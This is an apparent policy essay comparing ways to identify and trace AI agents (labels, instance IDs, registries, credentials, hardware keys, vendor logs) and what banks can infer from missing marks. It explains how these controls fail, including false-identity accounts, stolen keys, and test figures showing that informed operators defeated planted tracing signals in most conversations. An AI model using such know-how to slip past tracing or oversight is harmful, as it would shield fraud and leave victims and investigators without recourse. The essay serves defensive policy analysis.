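How well self-applied labels work depends mostly on what vendors do by default. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public documents of 30 widely used agents at the end of 2025. Only seven had published stable names and internet addresses that websites could use to verify them, and only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Six looked to websites like an ordinary Chrome browser. For 21, the index found no documentation that the agent disclosed by default that it was an AI system. Some products may disclose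 more than their documents mention, but these are low rates of disclosure for a group made up largely of established companies. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) likewise found that some chatbots fetched web pages under the names of ordinary browsers.

If a vendor signs every request its agents send, a careless customer complies without knowing it, as printer owners did for years with tracking dots. Criminals and governments can leave the identifying label off their agents, just as most people with ghost guns in California seem to have ignored the state's order to add serial numbers.

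Labels may also go unread, as most number plates did before automatic cameras. DataDome, a company that sells protection against bots, sent ten automated test visitors to each of 21,491 popular websites, and 65.3 per cent of the sites let all ten in (Rijo, 2026, *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*). The test measured whether sites stop automated visitors, not whether they read labels, but a site that let in all ten is unlikely to be checking signatures.

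An instance ID links an agent's action to a session, and through it to an account. On hosted models the deployer can attach the ID, so careless users can't leave it off. A criminal can still get a valid ID by opening an account in a false name, as Fox Tempest did hundreds of times with Microsoft's signing service. Chan and colleagues think people may hesitate to lend their IDs because a borrower could ruin the ID's reputation. That is probably true of most people, but straw buyers take a much bigger risk when they put their own names on federal gun forms.

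Misused IDs can also hurt innocent people. Chan and colleagues warn that an attacker's agent could pose as someone else's agent, and that the person accused might lack the expertise to show what went wrong. British drivers already have this problem with cloned number plates. The paper therefore advises investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive evidence, and recommends telling everyone who can see an ID when it has been compromised.

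### Registries and A-corps

When operators are careless, a registry's main difficulty is keeping its entries up to date. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million "non-human identities" (the credentials that software uses) in companies, which found 144 of them for every human identity. A company that starts thousands of agents will forget some of them. Britain's vehicle agency has lost track of some vehicles' keepers, even though cars change hands far less often than agents are started and stopped.

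Criminals would mainly target registration, as impostors and shell companies did with code-signing certificates. Arbel and colleagues note that each A-corp would cost money to register and fund, which should discourage people from creating them in bulk. Like Fox Tempest's prices, that cost would deter small-time scammers more than ransomware groups.

A registry is weakest against states, because a government can put a false owner in its own register. Arbel and colleagues suggest that countries could recognise each other's A-corps, as they already do with companies. If they did, banks elsewhere would accept the false entry as valid. Software companies handle a similar risk by no longer trusting a certificate authority's root certificate, but a government would find it much harder to reject another country's whole register. Even an honest entry may not help a foreign investigator, because governments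 would probably keep the right to refuse tracing requests on security grounds, as they did for small arms.

### Service checks and hardware keys

If a service requires a credential, an agent without one can't use it. This gives careless operators a practical reason to get one, just as American gunmakers have a practical reason to put serial numbers on their guns when every dealer has to record them. The service has to block agents without credentials, though. Windows only warns users about unsigned programs, and they can click past the warning.

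Criminals can still use a customer's account with or without the customer's knowledge, much as they get guns through straw purchases and theft. The credential is then genuine but identifies the customer, not the criminal. A state can do the same, or it can steal a key as Stuxnet's makers did. But the service can also see what the agent is trying to do and stop a suspicious payment even if the credential is valid.

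Keeping the key in a secure chip doesn't help if a criminal deceives the issuer, as Fox Tempest deceived Microsoft. A trace may end at a rented server, as some printer traces would have ended at a copy shop. Careless operators would get a hardware key automatically from a cloud company that offers it, but may not bother to set one up at home. A state can avoid cloud companies by building its own data centre.

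### Vendor logs

Vendor-log tracing is the only one of these methods that needs nothing from the operator. A legal mandate could also target just a few companies, since Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents in their index relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Polymer80 held a similar position among kit makers, which made ghost guns easier to control. But the index covers popular commercial products, so it isn't evidence about which models criminals choose.

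Watermarks in a model's text could not replace the logs. Chocron and colleagues point out that a watermark can at best identify the model, which millions of customers may share. A gun trace that stopped at the manufacturer would similarly fail to identify the buyer.

The same researchers tested how well their search works when the operator interferes with the text that reaches the model. Some of the simulated operators knew nothing about the signals that the police might plant, while others had the full list but did not know which five the police had picked:

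| Setting | No interference | Interference without the list | Interference with the list |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% |

The conversations are the worrying case because scams take place in them. Planting nine signals instead of five kept detection at about 85 per cent, although a vendor would need to know how many innocent conversations also matched with nine. Interference also degraded the agents' work. In conversations with nine signals, the altered messages lost more than a quarter of their names and numbers. In separate hacking runs, informed interference cut the share of exercises solved from 39 to 17 per cent in one set-up and from 31 to 9 per cent in another.

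The method should therefore work well for careless operators and many criminals who use hosted models, but less well for criminals who have studied it. It can apply to a state only when the state uses a hosted model, as the suspected Chinese group did with Claude Code.

These are rough judgements of how useful each design would be for tracing or stopping each group:

| Design | Careless operators | Criminals | States | Most likely failure |
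|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-applied labels | Good if the vendor adds them | Poor | Poor | Unmarked supply, unused marks |
| Instance IDs | Good on hosted models | Fair | Poor | Unmarked supply, false accounts |
| Registries and A-corps | Fair | Fair if identity checks are strict | Poor | Wrongly held marks |
| Credentials that services demand | Good | Fair | Poor for tracing, fair for stopping an action | Wrongly held marks |
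| Hardware keys | Good in the cloud, poor at home | Fair | Poor | Keys issued under false identities |
| Vendor-log tracing | Good on hosted models | Fair on hosted models | Poor, unless they use a hosted model | Unmarked supply |

### How much a bank learns from a missing mark

A bank that checks for marks has to decide what to do with agents that have none. Suppose that 10,000 agents approach it and 2 per cent of them, or 200, are malicious. A tenth of the malicious agents hold wrongly obtained marks, so 20 are marked and 180 are not. The other 9,800 agents are honest. What the bank can infer depends on how many of these carry a mark:

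| | 90% of honest agents marked | 99% of honest agents marked |
|---|---:|---:|
| Honest, marked | 8,820 | 9,702 |
| Honest, unmarked | 980 | 98 |
| Malicious, marked | 20 | 20 |
| Malicious, unmarked | 180 | 180 |
| Chance that an unmarked agent is malicious | 180 / 1,160 = 15.5% | 180 / 278 = 64.7% |
| Chance that a marked agent is malicious | 20 / 8,840 = 0.23% | 20 / 9,722 = 0.21% |

With 90 per cent of honest agents marked, more than five in six unmarked agents would still be honest. The malicious agents behave identically in both columns, so a missing mark becomes much stronger evidence only because fewer honest agents lack one. Under these assumptions, an unmarked agent is more likely than not to be malicious only once about 98.2 per cent of honest agents are marked.

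Actual compliance is nowhere near that. If the share of honest agents with a mark were 7 in 30, the share in the index with verifiable names and addresses, an unmarked agent would be malicious with a probability of 2.3 per cent. The bank would have learned almost nothing, since the figure for all agents is 2 per cent. (The index counts products, and a few popular ones could account for most of the traffic.)

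At very low compliance, a mark can even suggest that an agent is malicious. If only 1 honest agent in 30 signed its requests and a tenth of the malicious ones still obtained signatures, a marked agent would be about three times as likely to be malicious as an unmarked one. Something similar happened with TRUSTe's privacy certificates, although criminals would have little reason to obtain signatures if few banks asked for them.

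The bank doesn't need to be sure that an agent is malicious before refusing it. At 90 per cent compliance, refusing all unmarked agents turns away 980 honest ones and stops 180 malicious ones, or about 5.4 honest agents for each malicious one. That could be a good trade for large transfers, where one fraud may cost the bank far more than turning away five honest customers, but it would be a bad trade for questions about opening hours.

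The example also unrealistically assumes that criminals' behaviour stays fixed. Once the bank refuses unmarked agents, criminals have more reason to obtain marks wrongly, and more of them will try. Suppose that half of the malicious agents obtain one while honest compliance stays at 99 per cent. Refusing unmarked agents then stops only 100 of the 200 malicious agents, and the chance that a marked agent is malicious rises from 0.21 per cent to about 1 per cent.

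### What refusal costs honest users

Some groups would be more likely than others to have honest agents without marks. Many of these agents would belong to people who run their own models. Chan and colleagues expect such people to be locked out of services or forced to use a deployer unless someone gives them an easy way to get an ID. The owners might include a company that keeps confidential data in-house, as Hugging Face did when it investigated its intrusion, or a volunteer who can't or won't register. Critics of Google's developer register raised the same worry.

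Ordinary software would be caught as well. A small business may use a simple script to download its bank statements every night, and the bank may be unable to tell that script from an agent. Chan and colleagues (2025) note that traditional programs have no IDs and that extending an ID system to all of them could be infeasible.

Making marks cheap and automatic could reduce these costs. According to Chan and colleagues, encrypted web connections became normal without central enforcement because browsers and search engines pushed for them and Let's Encrypt automated the certificates. But those certificates verify only a website's address. If an agent's mark were as easy to get, compliance could approach 99 per cent among honest people and criminals alike. Stricter identity checks would keep out more criminals but also leave more honest people unmarked. No level of strictness avoids both problems,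 and certificate authorities have struggled with the same choice for years.

A service can also restrict unmarked agents without refusing them. For example, it could limit how much they do or ask the customer to confirm each payment. Google's one-day wait for unregistered Android apps is a precedent.

Chan and colleagues also proposed separate channels for agents that would be faster and more reliable than pages designed for people. They expected demand for these channels because agents had difficulty with ordinary web pages, but warned that the opportunity might not last. It may already have passed, since all seven agents in a 2026 experiment completed every task on ordinary web pages, usually within three minutes.

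### Where refusal is feasible

Refusal is most practical where a service already has to identify its customers and can check a credential quickly. Payments meet both conditions. Banks must know who holds an account, and Arbel and colleagues expect a registry check to take 100 to 300 milliseconds. The main gap is cryptocurrency, which lets people pay without a bank.

Cloud computing is another good candidate, because the provider bills someone for the machine. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that agents should have to provide more information before they rent AI chips. This would identify some agents that run on rented hardware and leave no model log, but it would not affect an operator who already owns a suitable computer.

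Account opening matters because one person with many accounts can look like many people. Chan and colleagues cite someone who collected millions of dollars from Spotify by streaming synthetic music through fake accounts. Tying each account to an identity would make this harder, but the service would have to ask every new customer for identification, including those who have never used an agent.

Refusal makes much less sense for ordinary browsing, and a website can usually limit its checks to a few pages. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports DataDome's figures for Muse, Meta's personal agent, which made 29.1 million requests in its first 12 days of full availability. In a sample of its traffic, 8.9 per cent of requests went to sensitive pages such as logins, payments and forms. Forms accounted for 81 per cent of these and received about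 eight times as many requests as login pages. Payments, account creation and shopping carts together made up less than 1 per cent of all requests. These figures cover one new agent on one company's network, but they suggest that a website could demand credentials for payments without checking most agent traffic.

### Where the analogies break down

A serial number identifies one gun, but a thousand copies of an agent can present the same mark at once if the key behind it is in an ordinary file. The principal can still be found, because all the copies lead to the same person unless a thief made some of them. Copying is more of a problem for controlling supply, since anyone who has a model's weights can copy them, whereas every ghost gun kit has to be manufactured. Running the copies still takes chips and electricity, so the number of capable agents at work is more limited than the number of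 files.

Another difference is that agents can pass as people. A car without plates is still obviously a car, so the police can stop it without also stopping pedestrians. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, built a test website where seven AI agents and 56 students booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum. The technical details of visitors' browsers were of limited use for telling them apart, partly because several agents shared the same ones. Typing, scrolling and mouse movements distinguished the agents from the students and from each other. A classifier using these differences detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's bot detection detected only one.

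Agents were still recognisable in early 2026, at least when compared with a small group of students on one website, but Wang and colleagues expect that future agents may behave more like people. Even a good detector would inconvenience many humans. If the bank's 10,000 agents arrived among a million people and the detector wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the people, it would stop 10,000 humans, as many as there are agents. A bank can manage this because its customers log in anyway. A forum that lets people post anonymously would have to give up some of that anonymity to keep out unmarked agents.

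The comparison with explosives is too pessimistic in one respect, because suppliers can check an AI agent again and again. A bomber needs materials only once, so suppliers have no later chance to refuse. An agent that works for months needs computing power the whole time, and usually money to pay for it. Arbel and colleagues observe that stored model weights can do nothing until someone runs them. They expect sellers of computing power to prefer registered customers, whom they can sue, to an anonymous agent with no bank account.

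Repeated checks also make revocation more useful for agents than it has been for time-stamped software. A service can require a fresh credential for each action, so revocation can stop an agent from making further payments even if it can't undo earlier ones. Someone still has to notice and report the abuse, and the issuer then has to revoke the credential.

Relying on suppliers gives little control over an operator who owns the hardware and pays only for electricity, and almost none over a state with its own data centres. It also does little about short jobs, because an agent can break into a system and finish within a single rental period, before any supplier has a reason to check it again.
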